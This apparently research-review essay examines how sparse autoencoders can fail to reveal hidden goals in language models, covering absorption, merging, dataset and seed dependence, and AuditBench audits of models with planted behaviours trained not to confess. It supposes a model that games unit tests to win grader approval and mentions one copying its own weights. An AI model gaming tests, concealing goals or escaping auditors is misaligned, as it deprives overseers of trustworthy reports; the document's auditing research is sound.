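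A first-letter task is also unusually favourable to absorption, because a word's first letter never changes and the hierarchy is exact. But Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* that absorption also systematically damages concept hierarchies in SAEs trained on visual data, both when a latent stops firing and in a softer, continuous form.

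### A hypothetical goal on coding tasks

The evidence so far concerns letters and images, so the following case is hypothetical. Suppose training has given a model the goal of winning its grader's approval, and the model represents this goal on essays, maths problems and programming tasks. On programming tasks, this representation is always active together with a feature for unit tests, the automatic checks that code must pass.

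The dictionary has a latent for the goal, labelled "seeking the grader's approval", which activates most strongly on essays with a grader's comments. But the "unit tests" latent has absorbed the goal's direction, so the approval latent does not activate on programming tasks.

An auditor notices that the model sometimes writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The latents active there are labeled "unit tests", "Python function definitions" and "unusual inputs". The auditor checks the approval latent, finds it at zero, and concludes that the cheating is a narrow programming habit and that the model pursues approval only when it writes essays. Both conclusions are wrong, even though every label is reasonable and the reconstruction may be perfect.

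The two-feature example shows how little the list says here. With full absorption, suppose the goal has strength $s$ on a programming task, instead of always 1. The approval latent then has the value

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1)$$

and the "unit tests" latent has the value 1 whatever $s$ is. The list looks the same at every strength from 0 to 1. If developers retrained the model and removed the goal from programming tasks, the auditor would see no change. The difference would be in the residual, because the reconstruction would still contain the goal's direction when the activation no longer did. If training instead made the goal stronger than usual, the approval latent would start to fire, so a comparison of two models could reveal it.

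Steering could also lead an auditor to suspect absorption. Increasing the "unit tests" latent would push the model towards pleasing the grader, perhaps even on an essay, which the latent's label wouldn't predict. In AuditBench, the latent that fired in the model that hardcodes test results also had a label about programming problems. There is no evidence that this latent had absorbed anything, but an auditor can't rule it out from the label.

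Absorption weakens the argument that a dictionary is unlikely to miss a goal that guides most of a model's choices. Such a goal is active often enough to get its own latent, but it also accompanies many specific situations, each of which may have a latent that can absorb it. The effect should be weaker where the goal is active in only some situations of a given kind, because the specific latent would then often add the goal's direction when the goal is inactive. How often absorption affects goals in real models is unknown.

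### Merging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider, but a dictionary with too few latents tends to merge features that occur together. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging and traces it to the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

The same two features show how it works. Suppose the SAE has only one latent, which uses the direction $\cos\theta\, w_1 + \sin\theta\, w_2$ both to read the activation and to rebuild it. At $\theta = 0$ it represents only the general feature. The average squared error is

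$$p_{10}\sin^2\theta + p_{11}(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

which is lowest when $\tan 2\theta = 2p_{11}/p_{10}$. With $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, the best angle is about 13 degrees. The latent then contains about a quarter as much of the specific feature as of the general one, and the error falls from 0.050 to 0.038. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found about the same proportion when they trained an SAE with one latent on features with these frequencies. When two features tended to avoid each other, the latent contained a negative amount of the second.

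One study measured merging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift away from the new one. In one case, a single added latent came to represent style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most represented the "rel" attribute, which web pages mainly use to link to style sheets. Merging was much more common in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it occurred in every dictionary, even at 65,536 latents.

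A merged latent might make a goal hard to notice because the latent's strongest examples, and therefore its label, reflect its main component. A rare goal could be a small part of many latents without being the main component of any.

In the extreme case, one general latent stands in for a whole family of specific features. *HiPACE* (2026) also calls this absorption, although here the specific features disappear behind the general one. Suppose $k$ related features are active together, such as apple, banana and pear, and each has an individual part of size $\alpha$ besides what they share. Representing them separately takes $k$ latents, while one shared latent saves $k-1$ of them but leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$. The shared latent is therefore cheaper once the penalty per active latent exceeds

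$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For three features with individual parts of size 0.5, this threshold is 0.375. An auditor would then see "fruit" but not know which fruit. If the family were kinds of dishonesty, the auditor would get a useful warning but not learn what the model was dishonest about.

### Choosing how many latents fire

An SAE with enough latents can still merge features if it is allowed to use too few latents at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 features. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and with an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct.

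The reconstruction error does not reveal this. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features, also limited to 5, had an error of 4.88. Someone choosing between them by reconstruction error would reject the correct one. Gradually raising the L0 of SAEs from 2 to 11 didn't fully help either, as they kept many incorrect latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Across more than 100 detection tasks, these dictionaries performed best with an L0 of around 200, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The OpenAI dictionary with the toxic persona latent used an L0 of 64, though the best L0 for GPT-4o is unknown.

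A single L0 may not suit every feature. The first-letter latents in Gemma 2 2B were most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, and the best value differed between letters. In one Gemma dictionary with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest checking L0 without labels by measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix the same features have more similar directions, and in artificial data this average was lowest at the correct L0. In one layer of Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the check is better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding the best one. It also requires training a series of SAEs.

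Shi and colleagues add that a merged latent can describe the model correctly, because the model may itself represent two correlated features as one. To check this, an auditor needs evidence from the model, such as whether it ever treats the two features differently.

### Latents made of smaller parts

The "unit tests" latent in the hypothetical case has a second component that its label leaves out. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such components by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. In earlier work, this method decomposed a latent for Einstein into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

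Shi and colleagues report that a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents explained about 55% of the variance in the latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, using about four meta-SAE latents for each direction. Many latents that look like single concepts are therefore partly combinations of more general ones. Sparsity training favors combinations for the same reason it favors absorption, because representing a red triangle with one "red triangle" latent activates fewer latents than using separate ones for "red" and "triangle".

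An auditor could use a meta-SAE to check whether latents for specific situations contain traces of a common goal. Chanin and colleagues hoped that extensions of the method might reduce absorption. But a meta-SAE that leaves 45% of the variance unexplained could easily miss a small but important component. For example, the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, so the letter accounted for only $0.12^2$, or about 1.4%, of the squared length of the latent's direction. The test also examines only the dictionary's directions, and doesn't show that the model itself builds its concepts from these parts.

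Leask and colleagues also tested whether larger dictionaries only rearrange what smaller ones contain. They moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Adding all the latents that had no close counterpart lowered the squared error by about 10%, so some of the extra latents contain new information. Others are finer versions of latents already in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of basic units, and suggest choosing a size to suit the task.

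### Latents that match a feature but never fire

A latent can also be silent without any hierarchy or absorption. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), 2 of 22 latents in the well-trained SAE were silent, although both had absolute cosine similarities above 0.999 with their features. The paper traces this to the small model used in the experiment, which compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions.

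The small model had represented these two features in directions opposite to those of two others, so each opposite pair shared a line. The SAE learned one latent per line. A latent can't have a negative value, so it fired for the feature on one side and never for the feature on the other. Better training wouldn't fix this, because the latent already lies almost exactly on the line.

When Bal instead forced such a latent to a negative value, this raised the feature's output, for one of the two features, about 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average. Someone who tested the latent by steering would conclude that it controls the feature, even though they would never see signs of the feature by watching the latent.

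Bal's figure of 17 silent latents out of 22 for the degraded SAE calls for some caution because it counts the nearest latent for every feature, however poor the match, and only about a tenth of the features in that kind of SAE had a close match. When Bal retrained both SAEs under stricter controls, 3 of 18 close matches were silent in the degraded SAE, and 2 of 22 were silent in the better one, as before.

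Bal also tested a public dictionary for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts. Only 7 had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those 7 latents never fired on text about its concept. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. These numbers are too small to estimate a rate for real models. The dense latents that come in opposite pairs also show that SAEs can use separate latents for the two opposite directions along a line.

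An auditor can easily check whether a latent fails to fire when it should by collecting inputs where the feature should be present and counting how often the latent fires. This check detects missed firings whatever their cause, including absorption, provided the inputs cover the relevant situations. In the hypothetical case, the approval latent would have fired on every input if the auditor had collected only essays.

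### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. As *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, it trains several nested dictionaries at once. The first group of latents has to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. With group sizes $m$ and reconstructions $\hat h_m$ that use only the first $m$ latents, the reconstruction part of the loss is

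$$\sum_m \lVert h - \hat h_m \rVert_2^2$$

This encourages general features to go into the small inner groups. If the "starts with S" latent is in a group that has no latent for "short", it has to fire on "short" too, or the inner reconstruction gets worse.

The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) compares more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs on eight measures, using Gemma 2 2B and the small model Pythia-160M. According to Shi and colleagues, widening the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and the scores for automatic labels in every design, but worsened absorption in every design except Matryoshka. An auditor who chose a dictionary for its reconstruction and readable labels would therefore tend to choose one with more absorption.

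At the largest width, with an L0 between 40 and 200, a Matryoshka design came first on five of the eight measures, but its reconstruction was only average for its sparsity. Chanin later audited the benchmark and recommended against two of its measures, partly because 11 of 35 trained dictionaries ranked above a dictionary of correct features on one of them. The audit didn't test the absorption measure. The benchmark also evaluated each dictionary only once, so small differences between designs may be noise.

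Matryoshka SAEs also merge features more, because each inner group is in effect a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs mix correlated features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso point out that merging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. They therefore gave the inner groups' losses less weight, so that the two errors would partly cancel. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 produced a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, they used five groups and gave each group's loss about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger group's. This did better than both the ordinary SAE and the standard Matryoshka SAE on three measures. They don't expect one set of weights to balance the errors for every feature.

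Nesting may not protect goals from absorption. Inner groups tend to hold features that are common in the dictionary's training text, and a goal that is active mainly when a model works as an agent may be rare there. Its latent would then be in an outer group, alongside the specific latents that could absorb it. Nesting also imposes a hierarchy that the model may not use. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

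Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, try to learn the hierarchy directly. Earlier methods looked for pairs in which the specific latent fires only when the general one does, but absorption breaks this pattern. Tree SAE adds a condition on how the two latents contribute to the reconstruction. It learned pairs of general and specific latents much better than existing SAEs and remained competitive on several standard benchmarks.

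### Several widths, groups of latents and probes

With ordinary SAEs, an auditor can compare dictionaries of several widths. A narrow dictionary may have a general latent that fires on programming tasks where a wide one has only a "unit tests" latent. The auditor can use such differences to decide where to look, but can't tell from them which dictionary is right, because the narrow dictionary's latent may combine separate features. The comparison also requires training more dictionaries and reading more labels.

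Reading latents in groups helps with splitting. Chanin and colleagues trained probes on the best one, two, three or more latents and looked for jumps in F1 score. For the letter L, the score rose by about 0.08 with the second latent and by less than 0.01 with each one after that. This suggested that the feature had split into two latents, one for upper case and one for lower case. Absorption is harder to undo this way, because the general latent may fail to fire on many specific cases, each with its own latent.

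Grouping latents without labels is harder still. Latents that absorbed a letter typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the letter's probe, so a search for similar directions would probably not connect them. Looking for latents that fire together wouldn't work either, because the general latent doesn't fire when the specific one does. The two-feature example suggests a more promising approach. The general latent's encoder direction there is $w_1 - \delta w_2$, so an auditor who already has a suspicious general latent could look for specific latents whose directions its encoder subtracts. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this asymmetry to detect absorption, but warn that it may have other causes.

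A probe avoids the problem because it is trained to detect the whole property, which a dictionary may split among several latents. The probe for S detected the letter in "short" when the latent did not, and no dictionary in the study matched the probes' accuracy. The auditor has to name the property before training a probe, but a dictionary can help identify it. In the hypothetical case, the approval latent on essays would suggest a goal, and the auditor could then train a probe for that goal and test the probe on programming tasks.

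The labels for such a probe shouldn't come from the latent alone. If the auditor labeled every token where the approval latent is inactive as lacking the goal, that would include the programming tasks, and the probe would learn to miss the goal there too. The auditor needs examples chosen on other grounds, such as pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the model expects a grade.

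## How training text, model version and random seed shape the dictionary

An SAE also learns from examples, though they are unlabeled. Whether a feature gets a latent depends on how often it occurs in the SAE's training text, which can differ greatly from how often it occurs when people use the model. Researchers usually train SAEs on web text. A feature that is active only during long agentic tasks, or only when the model classifies an interaction as real use rather than a test, may never occur in that text. Leaving it out then adds nothing to the training loss, so training does not push even a very wide dictionary to include it.

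Suppose a goal's feature is active on 1 token in 10,000 when the model works as an agent, and agent transcripts make up 1 token in 100,000 of the text used to train the dictionary. The feature then occurs about once per billion tokens. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary would need around a billion live latents for an even chance of including it. If the text were all agent transcripts, 10,000 live latents might be enough. This calculation assumes that the feature is active when the model reads about an agent at work. If it is active only when the model itself is acting, web text may not help at all.

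### A refusal direction that web text missed

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the training text can matter. In many chat models, a single direction in the activations largely controls whether the model refuses a harmful request. Researchers find it by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Kissane and colleagues tested whether two dictionaries for a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, could express this direction. They trained one on the Pile, a large collection made up mostly of web text, and the other on a million conversations with chatbots. Both dictionaries had 32,768 latents and were trained with the same settings on 400 million tokens.

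The two dictionaries scored similarly on the usual measures. On chat data, the chat dictionary explained 81% of the variance and the Pile dictionary 75%. But it took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to approximate the refusal direction better than one latent from the chat dictionary did. The chat latent fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Removing its direction from the model's activations prevented refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

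An auditor would have learned much less from the Pile dictionary's latents. Of the three latents whose average activations differed most between harmful and harmless requests, one often fired at the end of the assistant's answers and another on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The latent closest to the refusal direction fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it probably represented mentions of harm in general. Kissane and colleagues suggest this is because text about harm is common in the Pile but harmful instructions are rare.

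They also trained both kinds of dictionary on the base version of the model, before its chat training. The dictionary trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with the Pile, so in this case using the right text mattered more than using the right model version.

The experiment covered one small model and one SAE design, with a single training run per dictionary. It also required knowing the refusal direction in advance. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would have seen only the difference between 75% and 81%, and would have had no reason to suspect from it that an important latent was missing.

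### Dictionaries for a single subject

A dictionary has a limited number of latents, so training it on text about one subject should leave more of them for that subject's rarer features. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested this in *Resurrecting the Salmon* by training dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained roughly 15 to 20% more of the variance on medical text than the public ones Google had trained on broad data. The medical latents had labels such as "infectious mononucleosis" and "hair cells in the auditory system". On the same text, the latents that fired in a public dictionary included ones for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

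The residual also became smaller, and a linear map from the activation could predict less of it, which suggests that the medical dictionaries had learned features that the public ones left out.

The evidence doesn't support the claim by O'Neill and colleagues that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature a subject requires, because the nonlinear part of a residual can also contain ordinary features. Some of the gain may come from the uniform format of the exam questions. O'Neill and colleagues also trained even their million-latent dictionaries on only 49 million tokens, and Ghosh and colleagues found that latents were still far from settled at about that amount.

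Very few examples can be enough to collect text on a subject. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar web text from a large corpus, then fine-tuned a general dictionary on the retrieved text. The specialised dictionary had latents for more of the rare words in physics than one fine-tuned on the whole corpus.

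In another test, the researchers used five short professional biographies as the seed for finding training text. Their classifier was meant to identify people's professions, but it had learned only from male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead. To correct this, they removed latents related to gender. Using specialised dictionaries instead of general ones raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 12.5%. Five examples were enough to find the right kind of text, but the researchers already knew that they wanted biographies.

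A specialised dictionary also captures less of other text. The chat dictionary for Qwen explained 74% of the variance on the Pile, while the Pile dictionary explained 81%. An auditor who chose the wrong subject for the training text would have a worse view of everything else. Very narrow training text might also encourage splitting, since a dictionary with more latents than the subject has features could use the spare latents for particular combinations of features.

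Even a latent that works well on one kind of text may not work on another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered, and reported that the ones it found transferred inconsistently to other datasets.

### Choosing text without choosing a subject

Another option is to train the dictionary on text the model writes itself. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave several models only the start-of-text marker and trained dictionaries on what the models wrote next. They reasoned that text from other sources may lie outside what a model has learned to handle, so a dictionary trained on it picks up artefacts.

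Researchers trained each dictionary twice with different random seeds and counted how many latents had a close match in the other run. For Pythia 2.8B, a base model with no instruction training, the share was 29% when the dictionaries were trained on text the model had written itself and 13 to 22% when they were trained on three sets of instructions. But ordinary web text from the Pile gave more matching latents than self-written text for all five models in that comparison. However, classifiers that used latents from dictionaries trained on self-written text were more accurate in 12 of 18 comparisons.

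For an auditor, the main problem with such text is that it would seldom activate a goal that depends on a particular user or on access to particular tools. A model given no prompt mostly writes likely text, and Gemma 2B's samples began with only 0.4% of the words and word parts in its vocabulary. Cho and colleagues didn't test instruction-tuned or reasoning models, the kinds an auditor would usually want to examine.

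An auditor could also choose unusual activations to train the dictionary on. Ghosh and colleagues tried farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. In 79% of comparisons, it gave latents with better-scoring labels than random samples of the same size did, but reconstruction was usually worse. The activations chosen for Gemma 2 2B had norms 19 to 29% larger than average. The method therefore favours large activations and may miss a goal that doesn't produce them.

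Muhamed and colleagues changed the training loss instead, so that it gives more weight to examples the dictionary reconstructs badly. If $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ in a batch of $N$, their tilted loss is

$$\tilde L(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

When $t$ is close to 0, this is nearly the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose 999 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10. Under the ordinary average, each example has a weight of 0.1% in the training step. With $t = 1$, the example with a loss of 10 has a weight of about 89%. A rare feature could get a latent this way without anyone suspecting that it exists, provided that it occurs in the text and leaves a large enough error. Noise or odd formatting could also get extra weight.

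### The circularity and the case for deployment logs

Choosing text to expose a goal requires some idea of when the goal is active. That is circular if the dictionary is meant to reveal a goal nobody has thought of. Someone who suspects that a model favours its developer's employees can collect conversations with employees, but could just as well test for the favouritism directly.

The guess can be very weak, though. An auditor who trains the dictionary on logs of ordinary use has to assume only that the goal affects something in that use. Suppose agent transcripts make up 5% of the logs. The feature from the earlier example, active on 1 in 10,000 agent tokens, would then occur 5 times per million tokens, and by the same rule, about 200,000 live latents would give it an even chance of being included. Many dictionaries are larger than that. The auditor could improve the odds by sampling equally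 from each type of use, which requires knowing how people use the model but not what its goal is. Logs also record interactions with real users, so they cover goals that depend on the model believing it is deployed.

Nobody appears to have tested this with a hidden goal. A new model also has no logs before its release. Its developer could run an earlier model's logs through it, but the new model would then be reading another model's choices, and a feature involved in making its own choices might stay inactive. The developer could instead have the new model carry out simulated tasks, but it might recognise the simulation. Even a complete set of logs can't reveal a goal that the model has never had the chance to act on. For example, if a model would copy its own weights but no user has ever given it the chance, the logs may contain no example.

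### An old dictionary on a newer model

Auditors often have a dictionary for one version of a model and want to inspect a later version. Training a new dictionary takes a lot of compute, and reusing the old one makes the two versions easier to compare. But the old dictionary cannot add a latent for a direction that appeared during fine-tuning, so it can represent that direction only through its existing latents, if at all.

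If the new direction were unrelated to the old ones, it would barely show up in the dictionary's latents. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.02, and even the best match among 65,536 random latents would have a similarity of only about 0.1. The new direction would slightly raise or lower thousands of latents, but few would cross the firing threshold, and most of the direction would end up in the residual.

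Dictionaries trained on an earlier version of a model work better on later versions than this suggests. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained SAEs on the base versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and applied them to the chat versions. Moving from web text to chat data raised unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3. In the Qwen models it rose little at either step, perhaps because their base versions had already been trained on many conversations.

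Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active. They looked at the 13 to 17% of tokens on which a base model and its chat version had clearly different activations. Of the latents that fired for at least one version on those tokens, only 10 to 50% fired for both. The dictionary still captured part of what was specific to the chat model, so it seemed to represent the two versions with different latents.

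In a test on refusals, they took the 64 latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B whose average activation rose most on harmful requests and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. Only 5 of these were also among the top 64 for the base model. Removing the combined direction lowered the share of safe answers to harmful requests from nearly 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the refusal direction itself. Adding the combined direction to the activations on harmless requests made the model refuse about half of them.

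But the combined direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, which leaves about three quarters of the squared length unaccounted for. The missing part could be a new direction that came from fine-tuning. It could also be something the base model already represented but web text rarely activated, as the Qwen experiment would suggest. Comparing these reconstructions with ones from a dictionary trained on chat data might have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but Galichin and colleagues did not do this. They also mention research that supports the opposite view. In that research, dictionaries trained on both versions of a model found latents specific to the fine-tuned one, for behaviour such as using tools and apologising.

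An auditor who reuses a dictionary should therefore collect new examples to check its labels. A latent that fired on threats in web text may fire on something else in the chat model, and its old label would then be misleading. Training a second dictionary on the new model's activations would help capture directions the old one lacks, but matching latents between two dictionaries is difficult even when both were trained on the same model.

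### Two runs, two dictionaries

SAE training begins from random weights set by the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed, keeping the model, the data and the data order the same. They then paired the latents of two dictionaries to maximize overall similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

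Dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on part of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds shared only 30% of their latents, so an auditor who changed the seed would get a mostly different list. The overlap was 42% for dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Overlap fell as dictionaries got wider and rose with longer training. This is a problem for anyone looking for rare goals, because rare features need wide dictionaries.

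Latents without a partner tended to fire less often, and their labels were less accurate on average, but some were easy to understand. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest latent in the other dictionary fired on small groups of characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss interpretable features that another run finds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this more finely by training 96 TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 small. For each of the 16,384 latents in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while an unstable group of about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training data shrank the unstable group only up to a point, and at 10 billion tokens it still contained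 about 8% of latents.

The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels more often referred to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many. But these tests measured average effects on ordinary text, where a latent for a rare and harmful behaviour would also look unimportant, so they don't show that an auditor can ignore the unstable latents.

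Although individual unstable latents differed between runs, together they lay mostly in a smaller part of the activation space, which was much the same in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues used a simulation to show how this can happen. They created 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 more that all lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 features in nearly every run. For the 20 in the plane, a latent had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run, because there are many ways to divide up a plane and each run divided it differently. They don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

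Suppose a model represents several related aims, such as pleasing the user, avoiding conflict and appearing competent, within a plane like this. One run might produce a latent that mixes the first two aims, and another run a latent that mixes the last two. The labels for both latents would sound reasonable, but an auditor could reach different conclusions about the model's goals depending on the run.

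SAEs find well-labelled latents even in models with random weights, and retraining the SAE with different seeds can also help expose them. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared across seeds. A latent that keeps reappearing is more likely to reflect something in the model, though it could still be a systematic mistake.

### Making dictionaries identifiable

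A dictionary is identifiable if independent training runs are guaranteed to produce the same one. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have been too pessimistic about identifiability. For TopK SAEs on a language model, they report an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between matched latents from different runs. A large minority of latents could still have no good match. For example, if 60% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and 40% had 0.55, the average would be 0.79.

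They also adapt a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. It applies if no two sparse combinations of latents give the same activation, and if the training data contain a suitable set of examples that the dictionary rebuilds exactly. With $d$ latents, of which at most $k$ are active at once, the theorem guarantees that a suitable set exists with this many examples:

$$k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

For the paper's small simulation, with 16 features and 3 active at a time, the formula gives about 940,000 samples. That many are sufficient but not necessary, since the TopK SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly from 50,000. For 4,096 latents with 40 active, the formula gives more than $10^{190}$ samples, which no real dataset can contain, so the theorem provides no guarantee for real models.

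Even if the dictionary is stable, the interpretation of an activation might not be. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two encoders can use the same dictionary, reconstruct the activations equally well and still activate different latents. For example, three latents could lie in a plane, with directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The outer two add up to the middle one, so an activation at 60 degrees could appear as the middle latent alone or as the outer two together. An SAE that allows two active latents can reconstruct it equally well either way. If the labels were, in order, "flattery", "flattering a grader" and "exam marking", one auditor would see a specific aim and another would see two general topics.

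Nelson and colleagues show that the latents become nearly identifiable if the reconstruction is good, latents that occur together are close to perpendicular, and the training text is varied enough that no two latents always occur together. If a goal is active in every agent transcript and nowhere else, the training text can't separate it from the feature for working as an agent.

They made three changes to a TopK SAE. They allowed latents to have negative values, penalised overlap between latents that are likely to be active together, and replaced the encoder with one that works in several steps. The table shows how far the sets of active latents agreed between two runs, measured as the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either.

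| Design | Artificial data | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| With negative values | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| With the multi-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.38 |

The full method made the runs agree almost perfectly on artificial data, but on a real language model it did slightly worse than the plain TopK SAE, and simply allowing negative values worked best. A score of 0.40 means that about 23 of the 40 latents active on a typical token were the same in both runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution with the more complex encoder. Negative values also make labels harder to write, since one latent may then stand for two opposite things.

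### What pooling several runs recovers

An auditor who can't make one run reliable could train several and read all of them. If a feature gets a latent in a share $p$ of runs, and runs are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs has it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a single run finds a feature with probability $p = 0.3$, the chance that at least one of five runs finds it is 83%. With $p = 0.05$, it takes about 45 runs to reach 90%. Pooling runs is therefore a practical way to recover features that each run has a moderate chance of finding.

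Training dictionaries with several seeds also gives researchers many more latents to read. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia 160M with different seeds, and about 35% of the latents in each, roughly 103,000 in total, had no match in any of the other eight. The share fell slowly as they added seeds and seemed to be levelling off above zero, so a few more runs would not have completed the list of latents.

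Gerasimov and colleagues got a shorter list by merging near-duplicates from many runs, keeping the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often, and briefly training a new dictionary that started from those latents. The new dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations about as well. But latents that reappear often also tend to be the common ones, so an auditor looking for a rare goal might be discarding the latents they need.

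When features share a plane, pooling can recover the plane but not the individual features. More runs would only add more ways of dividing the plane. The auditor would still learn that the model represents something in that plane, and could test how the model behaves as its activations move around it. Pooling doesn't correct absorption either, because absorption lowers the training loss in every run.

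All the runs also train on the same text. If a goal is never active in that text, $p$ is probably close to zero, and even a hundred dictionaries will likely miss it.

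## What audits of models with planted goals show

To learn which of these problems matter in practice, researchers train a goal or behaviour into a model and test whether auditors can find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can grade the audit and often tell whether a failure came from the model, the dictionary or the auditor.

### A borrowed dictionary and generic prompts

AuditBench is the largest of these experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. Some models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Each model then had one of two kinds of training not to confess, for a total of 56 models. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then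 submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was correct. It had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

The company Goodfire had trained the SAE on the original Llama model, so the SAE could show a planted behaviour only through latents it already had. The agent also couldn't choose which text to run it on, because the tool always returned the latents for the same 50 generic prompts. AuditBench therefore tests one convenient way of using an SAE, and an auditor who ran the SAE on suspicious conversations might do better.

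With chat alone, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The SAE gave little benefit on any type of model. Some other tools that use activations did better, especially activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five activation-based tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, success was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that noisy tools can distract an agent from questions it would otherwise have asked. The best tool had a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. It raised success to 58.0% without using activations.

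The SAE's best result was on a model with planted scepticism about AI regulation, which the agent found in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and 8 of 16 with it. If the SAE made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur in under 1% of such comparisons. But the study compared 12 tools with chat alone on 56 models, so a few gaps of this size could be luck. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model to tune their tools. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the latents concerned AI governance and the agent then asked about AI policy. But on the same model, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with each of two tools that only generate varied prompts.

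Since the SAE tool takes no input, the agent presumably saw much the same list of latents in every run. In the eight failed runs, half of the total, it therefore probably had the relevant evidence but didn't infer the right hypothesis from it.

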